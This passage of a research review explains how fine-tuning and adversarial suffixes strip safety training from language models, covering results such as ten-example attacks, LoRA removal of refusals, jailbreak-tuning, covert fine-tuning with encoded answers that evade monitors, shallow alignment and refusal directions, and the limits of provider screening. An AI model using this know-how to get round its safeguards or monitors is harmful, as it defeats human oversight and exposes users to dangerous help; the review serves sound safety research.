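where θ stands for the model's weights. GCG, the suffix search, minimises the same kind of quantity, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the prompt. Fine-tuning keeps the prompts fixed and changes the weights. This is a much easier search, because weights are ordinary numbers and the trainer can shift all of them slightly at once:

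θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A few examples can affect many other requests because the model uses the same weights for every answer. After one small step of training on a request *x*, the loss on some other request *x′* changes by about

−η ∇L(x′) · ∇L(x)

If both requests call for similar changes to the weights, the product of the gradients is positive and the loss on *x′* falls too. A safety-trained model refuses to help with both malware and bomb-making, and training it to stop refusing one seems to make it less likely to refuse the other, even though the subjects have little in common. The training doesn't have to teach programming or chemistry, because the model learned both in pretraining. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) also concludes that fine-tuning broadly removes the guardrails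 and reveals behaviour that was already there.

Unlike a suffix, a change to the weights affects every later conversation, and after the simplest fine-tuning attacks the user can just ask.

### The founding study

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how much three kinds of training data weaken a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API, which let them choose only the data and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, where they could change every weight.

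To measure harm, the researchers wrote or collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (the instruction carried out in full). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. As a check, four of the researchers scored 400 answers themselves, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4's. Agreement on whether an answer was harmful at all was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

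The first kind of data paired openly harmful requests with compliant answers. The second had no harmful content but trained the model to adopt a new persona devoted to obedience. For the third, Qi and colleagues used ordinary datasets that developers train on to make models more useful. These were Alpaca and Dolly, which are collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which is used to train models to discuss images.

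| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 persona examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

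The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model, which the researchers used before and after training.

None of the test instructions appeared in the harmful training data, so the models had generalised from very little. Fine-tuning Llama on ten examples for five epochs updated its weights five times. Meta and OpenAI had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

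The persona examples tested screening, since a company can refuse to train on data that its filters flag. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten examples. The attack still depends on wording, though. In the tests, Qi and colleagues addressed the model by its new name and left the persona's instructions in place. The same wording had not worked before training, so the fine-tuning made the difference, but the tests don't show how the model would respond to a plain request. The attack also took longer on GPT-3.5, where the harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three epochs and 87.3% after ten.

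GPT-3.5 lost little of its ability after training on 100 harmful examples. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general conversation and reasoning, fell from 8.00 to 7.46, still well above the 6.86 of the largest Llama 2 chat model. Training on the persona examples lowered the score more, to 6.62, and training on Alpaca lowered it to 6.68.

### Losing safeguards by accident

The harmless datasets had a much smaller effect than the harmful examples. On GPT-3.5, harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate by 85 to 90 percentage points, and harmless data raised it by 19 to 26. On Llama, harmful examples raised it by 50 to 80 points and harmless data by 12 to 19. Qi and colleagues removed the examples that touched on safety before fine-tuning, about 1,900 of the 52,000 in Alpaca, to imitate a customer who takes no precautions. Fine-tuning on the original dataset might weaken the safeguards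 less.

Training settings also matter. Fine-tuning Llama on Alpaca with the recommended settings raised its harmfulness rate to 16.1%. Using smaller batches and a learning rate two and a half times as high raised it to 46.4%. Training for more epochs did not increase harmfulness, perhaps because overtrained models also became worse at writing harmful answers. Safeguards were consistently among the weaker ones for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, which may mean that the original safety training had covered these categories less thoroughly.

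Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets some of its safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against caution. Researchers have since proposed other causes, including a few unusual training examples, aggressive settings and the geometry of the loss. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists these explanations but argues instead that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that produces refusals.

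Later measurements confirm the effect, but its size varies. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safeguards of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, though less than training on harmful data did. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026), Guo, Xu and colleagues compare their own attack with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. The ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score by 44 points on Sorry-Bench but only 6 on AdvBench, the test set from the original GCG paper, so a customer who checked only AdvBench would think the model almost unharmed.

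Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model much more harmful than it did in the founding study. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), OpenAI's filter blocked an attempt to fine-tune GPT-4 on harmful data but allowed harmless data, which raised the model's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on the same five-point scale. Alpaca had raised GPT-3.5's average only from 1.29 to 2.47. The harmless data for GPT-4 included 100 examples with safe answers from a safety dataset, 1,000 examples from Alpaca, and a task of continuing passages from books. Harmless datasets evidently differ widely in their effects, so the lower figures for Alpaca and Dolly don't reliably predict what another dataset will do.

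### GPT-4 and Llama 2

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, found that GPT-4 resisted fine-tuning attacks no better than GPT-3.5, although it was the strongest model available and could reasonably have been expected to do better. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of refusal training.) They trained GPT-4 through its API on 340 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers to 59 test prompts rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. They counted an answer as harmful if it complied, even if it also tried to dissuade the user. The original 6.8% was four prompts, one of which asked for tax advice, so not every test prompt was dangerous.

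Zhan and colleagues estimated the total cost at under $245, most of it for writing the prompts. The trained model scored almost as well as the original on standard tests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 81.3% and the original scored 82.0%. OpenAI responded to their disclosure by filtering some harmful prompts, but at the time of writing the training examples still passed the filter.

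With open weights the attacker needs no company's permission to train. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Where the model multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, the adapted version computes

h = Wx + BAx

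and training changes only *A* and *B*. These are long, thin matrices with few numbers in them. If *W* is 8,192 by 8,192, it has 67 million weights, and an adapter with an inner dimension of 8 needs about 131,000, or 0.2% as many. *B* starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

Lermen and colleagues used one GPU and a budget of under $200 to cut the 70-billion-weight model's refusals from 744 of 783 harmful requests to 5. Its scores on MMLU and a second general test each rose by one percentage point. The harmful requests were plainly worded, so the result is good evidence that requests to a fine-tuned model don't need special wording. The test counted only refusals, so it is weaker evidence about the quality of the answers.

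The cost soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that standard methods removed the safety training of Llama 3 in five minutes for less than $0.50 on the 8-billion-weight version, and in 45 minutes for less than $2.50 on the 70-billion one. The result can be an adapter smaller than 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies of the model, so only one person has to do the training.

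### Jailbreak-tuning

By 2025 companies were screening the data that customers uploaded, so attacks that worked in 2023 might no longer work on commercial models. But FAR.AI, a research non-profit, reported in *Illusory Safety* (2025) that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were still vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks.

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues followed in July 2025 with *Jailbreak-Tuning*, a larger study from the same organisation. They trained models to comply with a particular jailbreak prompt and then used that prompt on them. They tested five OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1, three Gemini models and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI and the service that offered Claude screened training data, but Google did not.

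Answers were scored with StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful prompts for which a judging model rates each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible). The strongest form of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.8 or more on every model. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 when trained on harmful examples alone. Without fine-tuning, several strong jailbreak prompts scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. Training jobs on the commercial models cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

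Jailbreak prompts that worked better on the models before fine-tuning also tended to produce more harmful models when Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned on them. This suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit related weaknesses. However, few of the prompts worked well by themselves, and the researchers cannot fully explain why adding one to the training data has such a large effect.

The researchers conclude that a company which releases a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is equally capable and will help with anything. The evidence that it will help is strong, but whether it is equally capable is less certain, because StrongREJECT rewards specific and convincing answers without checking whether they are correct. The researchers relied on MMLU to measure capability. After jailbreak-tuning, three of the four OpenAI models they tested scored about the same as before,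 while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. They did not test agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions.

### How little data is enough in 2026?

In 2023, fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to undermine GPT-3.5's safeguards. Murphy and colleagues found that ten harmful examples could still remove nearly all refusals from newer open models with 8 billion weights. Microsoft researchers (2026) weakened the safeguards of 15 open models with up to 20 billion weights by fine-tuning them on a single prompt, a request for an alarming fake news story. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B became more compliant in every category of Sorry-Bench, including violence and other subjects that the prompt did not mention.

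Qi and colleagues gave the model finished answers to imitate. Microsoft used one prompt with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers of its own, a second model scores them for compliance, and the process repeats. The scores add a lot of information, so training on one prompt is less minimal than it seems. Microsoft also points out that safety training still reduces harmful output in many real deployments.

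Attackers can weaken a model's safeguards without using harmful training data. Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that someone might look for the harmless examples that do the most damage. Guo and colleagues designed such a set by editing ordinary examples so that training on them disrupts refusals. This training lowered safety scores by about 50 percentage points on average across 16 models. On AdvBench, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 99.6% to 43.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.6% to 54.0%. A thousand examples were enough for the open models. For the three commercial models, they used the whole dataset because the companies' services allow only limited changes to the weights.

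The same paper makes a rare direct comparison with adversarial suffixes. Guo and colleagues tested GCG suffixes and fine-tuning on three open models, using three sets of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the edited data weakened safety more in eight of the nine cases. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG lowered the AdvBench safety score from 94.4% to 85.7%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 33.7%. However, Guo and colleagues did not try to preserve the models' general ability, so an attacker might end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is less useful.

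Screening did not fully protect commercial models either. Kazdan et al. (2026) report in *No, of Course I Can!* attack success rates of 57% on GPT-4o and 72% on Claude Haiku. OpenAI paid them a $2,000 bounty, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability. The commercial models in these 2026 papers are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not measure how the leading models of late 2026 would respond to fine-tuning.

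### Could an attacker get the same help elsewhere?

To fine-tune a model on harmful answers, an attacker first needs some harmful answers. Zhan and colleagues generated theirs with an uncensored version of Llama 2, then used them to fine-tune GPT-4. This raises the question of what the attack gains, since anyone who wanted those particular answers could have got them from Llama 2 alone.

The fine-tuned model also answers questions that its training data did not cover. Zhan and colleagues tried 16 prompts that were harder and potentially more dangerous. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered ten directly and the other six after further manipulation in the conversation. One of those six was about modifying a weapon, which open models of the time struggled with. The researchers judged the answers useful by reading them, which is weaker evidence than testing whether the instructions work.

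An attacker also gains the stronger model's general ability. The fine-tuned GPT-4 scored 81% on MMLU and GPT-3.5 scored 69%, even though a weaker model had written the training answers. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, also from FAR.AI, reports that the gap between models with and without safeguards often widens with size, based on tests of Llama 3. The persona examples of 2023 and the edited data of 2026 contained no harmful answers, so an attacker would not have had to find any first.

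How much an attacker gains therefore depends mainly on what is already available without safeguards. Removing refusals from a model that a company offers for fine-tuning adds little if the best freely available model is as capable, but if the company's model is well ahead, removing them gives the attacker abilities that they could not easily get from another model.

The objection does not apply to accidental loss of safeguards, where nobody was looking for harmful content. Qi and colleagues give the example of an education company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for schoolchildren and trusts the original developer's safety training to survive. If that training doesn't survive, the pupils are exposed to harmful answers.

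## Why is safety training so easy to undo?

Adversarial suffixes and fine-tuning can both make a model answer harmful requests on subjects the attacker never worked on, even though a suffix changes the prompt and fine-tuning changes the weights. Some researchers looking for a common cause have compared a model's answers before and after safety training, and found that the training changes little beyond the first few words. Others have studied the model's internal activity, and found that refusing depends on a small part of it.

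### The first few words

Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 fine-tuning study. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that the model's safety depends mostly on these openings. They call the problem shallow safety alignment, meaning that training changes the probabilities of the first few tokens and leaves the rest of the answer nearly unchanged.

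If that is right, a model without safety training should look safe once someone supplies the start of a refusal. The base Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its response began with one of five stock refusals, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. In ordinary text, the thing refused rarely comes right after the refusal, so pretraining alone is enough to make a model continue a refusal.

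The researchers also compared trained and untrained models token by token. They took harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. They then measured how much the two models' predictions for token k differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(k) = Σᵥ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the probability the trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the untrained model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when both models give every token the same probability.

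Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to a harmful answer. At the first position, the trained model gives the refusal token a probability of 98% and the harmful one 2%, while the untrained model gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.98 × log(9.8) + 0.02 × log(0.022), or about 2.2. After ten harmful tokens, the trained model gives 15% and 85%, and the untrained model still gives 10% and 90%. The divergence is now about 0.01, so the trained model is hardly safer than the untrained one. In real Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was also much larger over the first few tokens than later.

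Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example answers don't start giving harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, it almost never gets a penalty for what it would have written after a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why safety training changes early tokens more than late ones. When training raises the probability p of a token, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. A token at 1% gets a push of 0.99 and a token at 99% gets 0.01. Even before safety training, the model can predict the rest of a refusal fairly well once it has begun, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. The proof assumes that late tokens are almost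 certain, but in the Llama models they measured, the average probability levelled off at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The argument therefore doesn't fully explain why late tokens change so little.

### How both attacks use the opening

A shallow safeguard can fail when something changes the opening of the model's answer. Qi and colleagues showed this by prefilling, which means writing the start of the answer for the model. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time after five prefilled harmful tokens, and 57.0% of the time after 40. The GCG suffix search exploits the same weakness, since its loss function favors suffixes that make an agreeable opening more likely.

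Fine-tuning also acts mostly on the opening of a response. When the researchers trained the model on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where the safety-trained model's predictions differed most from the new answers. Fine-tuning reversed the effects of safety training fastest at the tokens where those effects had been largest. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

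These measurements show where the changes are, but not whether they cause the failure. Better evidence comes from training models differently and testing whether the attacks still work.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. The harmful part was up to 100 tokens long, and they left it out in about half of the training cases. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on these examples, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness.

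| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on the 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Prefilling almost stopped working, as expected, since the training examples closely resemble it. GCG's success rate on the 330 instructions fell by about half, which was early evidence that suffixes do more than set the opening of the model's reply. Harmful fine-tuning still made the model unsafe, though in several cases less so than before.

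Recovery training also tends to work only when harmful text appears where it did in the training examples. After Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2 to recover from harmful openings, it gave harmful answers 9.0% of the time when the opening contained 50 harmful tokens, but 22.3% of the time when the same amount of harmful text appeared partway through a refusal. Training on harmful text at many positions cut the second rate to 3.4% and lowered GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5%.

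Other researchers let the model take back what it has written. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains the model to produce a special marker and start again when its answer turns unsafe. The software then deletes everything before the marker. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes deleting less of the answer, by having the model output the type of violation and how far to go back.

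Shallow safety training doesn't seem inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

### Holding the first tokens in place

If fine-tuning does its damage through the first few tokens, a company could limit how far those tokens move. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss so that each token's gradient is multiplied by

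w = 2 / (1 + ρ^β)

where ρ is how many times more likely the token has become than in the original model. At the start ρ is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. A large β makes w shrink quickly as the token becomes more likely. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as before, the third token of an answer gets only 2% of the normal push, while the thirtieth still gets 89%.

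On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 88.9%, compared with 4.6% for constrained fine-tuning. When the data trained the model to adopt an obedient persona, the rates were 79.5% and 8.1%. The constraint also reduced accidental damage. Training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers to 23.4% without the constraint and 3.2% with it. The constraint barely affected the quality of the summaries, but it lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%.

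Protecting mainly the first tokens during fine-tuning prevented most of the harm, which is the best evidence that those tokens matter there. This protection works only if the defender controls the training, since anyone with the weights can train with the ordinary loss instead.

### A direction for refusal

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. A direction is a pattern across that list, and it can be strong or weak in a given representation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. They compared the average representations of harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

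"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that, in each model tested, one direction in the model's internal activations controlled refusal. Removing it made the model stop refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and one model wouldn't list the benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous. Models with the direction removed scored about the same as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Refusal therefore seems to be largely separate from the abilities it restrains, which would explain why attackers can remove it so easily.

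Arditi and colleagues also tested an adversarial suffix on a small Qwen model. The suffix reduced activity along the refusal direction to roughly the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. They tried only one adversarial suffix on one model, so the result is suggestive at best.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later identified several directions that affect refusal independently, though each additional one had a weaker effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those where a model lacks an ability or needs more information, and found distinct directions for them. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so refusal may still be simple to control despite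 its more complicated structure.

Recognising harm is also separate from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) locates the signal for harm at the end of the user's instruction and the signal for refusal in the fixed formatting tokens that chat software adds after it. Removing those tokens lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%.

Different jailbreaks suppress different signals in the model. *HARC* (2026) found that a well-known role-play prompt suppressed the signal for refusal but not the signal for harm, that prompts rewritten by another model suppressed the harm signal, and that requests disguised as code suppressed both. The harm signal returned while the model was writing its answer, although more weakly for requests disguised as code. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this signal was still easy to detect deep into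 an answer if the researchers reinserted the formatting tokens. Recovery training can use the harm signal because it is often still present after the model has failed to refuse.

### How a suffix captures attention

A model uses attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) analyzed attention to study 1,200 GCG suffixes made on Google's Gemma2-2B. The most important link ran from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the answer. When the researchers cut that link, almost every jailbreak that had worked now failed.

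The researchers tested whether cutting the link stopped jailbreaks only by preventing the suffix from producing an agreeable opening. They wrote the opening themselves and cut the link again, and for most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed. A strong suffix must therefore keep affecting the answer after the opening is in place, which the shallow-alignment account doesn't predict.

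The suffixes worked by displacing the harmful instruction in the model's attention. At the last token before the answer, they contributed over 1.5 times as much to the attention output as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the instruction's contribution fell almost to zero. Suffixes that dominated the attention output more tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the most predictive layer.

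Ben-Tov and colleagues then used this to build a defence that reduces the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to a tenth of their size. GCG's success rate fell from about 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1, and scores on general tests dropped by about two points or less. But the suffixes came from searches on undefended models, so an attacker who searches with the defence switched on might do better.

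### Do models that reason first escape the problem?

Evidence from open models is mostly discouraging about whether reasoning makes safety training harder to undo. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In principle this should help, because the model can consider a request at length instead of depending on the first few words of its answer.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open reasoning models, the largest being OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, based on its internal activity at the first token of reasoning. Given one prompt that the model refused and one that it answered, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

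Deciding early can be reasonable, since some requests are plainly harmful, so Ri and colleagues also compared the models with reasoning on and off. The usual outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. With reasoning on, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A minority of chains of thought swung between refusing and complying, and 71% to 92% of those swings had no significant effect on the answer.

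Extra safety training mostly made the models refuse more of everything. One method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another method raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 71.7%. The researchers chose especially difficult harmful prompts, so these compliance rates are probably higher than they would be on standard tests. They didn't test large commercial models.

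Reasoning can also create new ways to fail. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes models whose internal signal for refusal stays high through most of the reasoning, then drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), models further trained on harmless reasoning tasks produced reasoning that led them to comply with harmful requests, with no attacker involved. A small amount of safety reasoning in the training data largely prevented this. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-weight model. Both refused every harmful aim stated outright, but refused less reliably when they had to infer the aim from fragments.

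Some results from late 2026 are more hopeful. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety. The trained models showed a large KL divergence from the untrained model throughout their answers to harmful requests, but little on ordinary ones. *ShallowDefend* has the model assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. This removes the dependence on a refusal's first words, but overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so part of the weakness now lies in the decision.

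### What each account explains

Adversarial suffixes and fine-tuning both appear to work because a model's refusals are largely separate from its ability to do what it refuses. They exploit this separation in different ways, and neither account fully explains both.

Shallow alignment explains why searching for a suffix that makes the model's reply open agreeably works, and why six fine-tuning updates can undo months of training. It doesn't explain why the suffix still matters once that opening is in place. It also explains little about jailbreaks that put the request in a cipher or an unusual language, where the model may fail to recognise the harm at all.

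The refusal direction explains why both attacks can affect so many subjects. If refusals on many subjects depend on the same few signals, one suffix can work for many requests, and training on one subject can affect others. But Arditi and colleagues did not show that fine-tuning works by weakening this direction, and they warn that the largest commercial models may be different. Attention capture helps explain how suffixes suppress refusal, but it does not apply to fine-tuning.

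Another theory covers only fine-tuning. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), Ji and colleagues used the mathematics of data compression to argue that further training pulls a model back towards its pretraining, because what it learned from a small dataset is more easily undone than what it learned from a large one. If so, safety training would be fragile no matter which part of the answer it affected, and extending it deeper into the answer might not be enough.

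Safety training does change more than refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* describes setting to zero the weights that contributed most to a model's harmful answers, about 0.001% of the total or fewer. The model then produced far less harmful content even when it could not refuse, and it could still explain why a request was dangerous. Harmful and harmless abilities were easier to separate in safety-trained models than in models without safety training, which suggests that the training had reorganised the model internally. However, fine-tuning on harmful examples still brought back most of the harmful output.

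## Can a company let customers fine-tune its models safely?

A company with a fine-tuning API keeps the model's weights and sees all the data its customers upload, so it can intervene where the publisher of an open-weight model cannot. It can screen the training data, mix in safety examples, test the finished model, filter its answers and restrict who may train it. These checks stop careless customers and simple attacks, but researchers have beaten the automatic ones even when they were used together. The most promising improvement is a check that examines the model's internal activity instead of its text, but it has had little testing against attackers who try to evade it.

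Zhou and colleagues treat customers who fine-tune models as a separate class of attacker, because someone who can upload training data may remove a model's refusals or implant new behaviour. In the 120 studies they reviewed, researchers tested defences on live services less than half as often as they tested attacks. Public evidence about the companies' own checks therefore comes largely from people trying to bypass them.

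### Screening the training data

The first check comes before training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how the company screens data for customers who fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on its Azure cloud service. An automatic system checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a severity threshold, which customers cannot change, the training job fails and the customer is told which categories were responsible. The system has no separate category for fraud or malware.

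OpenAI screens uploaded data too, and its filter works well on openly harmful examples. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) submitted an undisguised harmful dataset. The filter flagged 99% of it, and OpenAI refused to run the job. At the time, a single flagged example was enough for a refusal. By 2025, OpenAI was rejecting datasets with "too many" violations.

Screening can only find harmful content, but fine-tuning can weaken refusals without any, as the persona examples and the ordinary instruction datasets of 2023 showed. Rejecting data that merely looks odd would risk turning away honest customers, who often fine-tune because their data is odd, full of product codes or legal shorthand. Halawi and colleagues point out that it is hard to define normal data without excluding such customers. A small dataset isn't a warning sign either, since OpenAI's customer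 guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets the minimum at ten examples, the same number that undid GPT-3.5's safeguards in 2023.

### Mixing in safety examples

A company can add its own examples of refusals to the customer's data, so that the model keeps training on them while it learns the new task. This is meant to keep the model from forgetting how to refuse, which is the likely problem when a customer means no harm.

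It does much less against a deliberate attack, because a model can learn to refuse in one context and comply in another. Halawi and colleagues trained GPT-4 to behave normally on ordinary requests and to comply with harmful ones when they arrived in a disguised form. They added refusals to the training data themselves to make the finished model look safe. The refusals reduced the model's compliance with plainly worded harmful requests from 7.7%, which might have given the attack away, to zero.

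### Testing the finished model

After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which ones it failed. It also advises customers to run their own tests. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and checks for the same four kinds of harm it looks for in the training data.

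This is the only check that measures the effect of training directly. It can catch a model that stopped refusing harmful requests after training on harmless data, which screening would pass. But its results can be unstable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models and found that fine-tuning made safety scores less consistent when researchers repeated the test or changed a minor detail of training, such as the random seed. A model near the threshold might therefore pass on one run and fail on the next.

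A test with a fixed set of questions also misses behaviour that those questions do not trigger. After the fine-tuning attack by Halawi and colleagues, GPT-4 looked slightly safer on plainly worded AdvBench requests, because it complied with even fewer than the original model's 0.6%. But it followed 99.4% of the same requests when they were disguised.

### Filtering answers and reviewing customers

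Once the model is in use, safety classifiers are a good backstop against the simpler attacks, because a model that has only lost its refusals still writes harmful answers in plain words, which a filter can recognise. But in the experiment by Halawi and colleagues, the harmful answers were encoded, and GPT-4, acting as the judge, flagged only 4.2% of them before the researchers decoded them.

A company can also review the customer, which does not require understanding any particular text. It can ask who the customer is and what the model is for. This kind of restriction, rather than any automatic check, kept the 2024 attack out of public reach. Halawi and colleagues had access through OpenAI's programme for outside testers, while ordinary access to GPT-4 fine-tuning was limited to trusted commercial partners.

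Privacy commitments make it harder to re-examine a customer's dataset when a fine-tuned model later behaves suspiciously. Microsoft, for example, runs its evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, does not store training data for these evaluations, and keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. Businesses have good reason to want this privacy.

### Why examples that are each harmless can add up to harm

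The weakness found in 2024 could have been temporary. Halawi and colleagues expected attackers to keep inventing new disguises as better monitors learned to read the old ones. A newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could decode both disguises the researchers had used.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that better monitors will not be enough as long as they are pointwise, meaning that they judge one item at a time. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built attacks in which every training example and every later conversation is harmless and looks natural, and the harmful information lies only in a pattern across them.

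The logic is simple. Let H be the set of single items that honest customers send, and let c(x) be a check that looks at one item x and either passes or blocks it. A usable check has to pass nearly everything in H:

c(x) = pass, for nearly all x in H

If every item in a fine-tuning attack could also appear in honest data, a check that examines items one at a time will pass the attack. A more accurate check does not help, because no single item differs from honest data. A bank has the same problem if it looks at each deposit separately and someone splits a large sum into many small ones.

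The argument assumes that companies permit some requests containing harmful text, provided the task is harmless. OpenAI's published rules allowed users to have such text translated, summarised or classified, which content moderators need to do. The argument also assumes that a model can answer the same sort of request in several equally ordinary ways, so its choice among them can carry information. Davies and colleagues used only answers that the original model was reasonably likely to give, so a filter for improbable text does not flag them.

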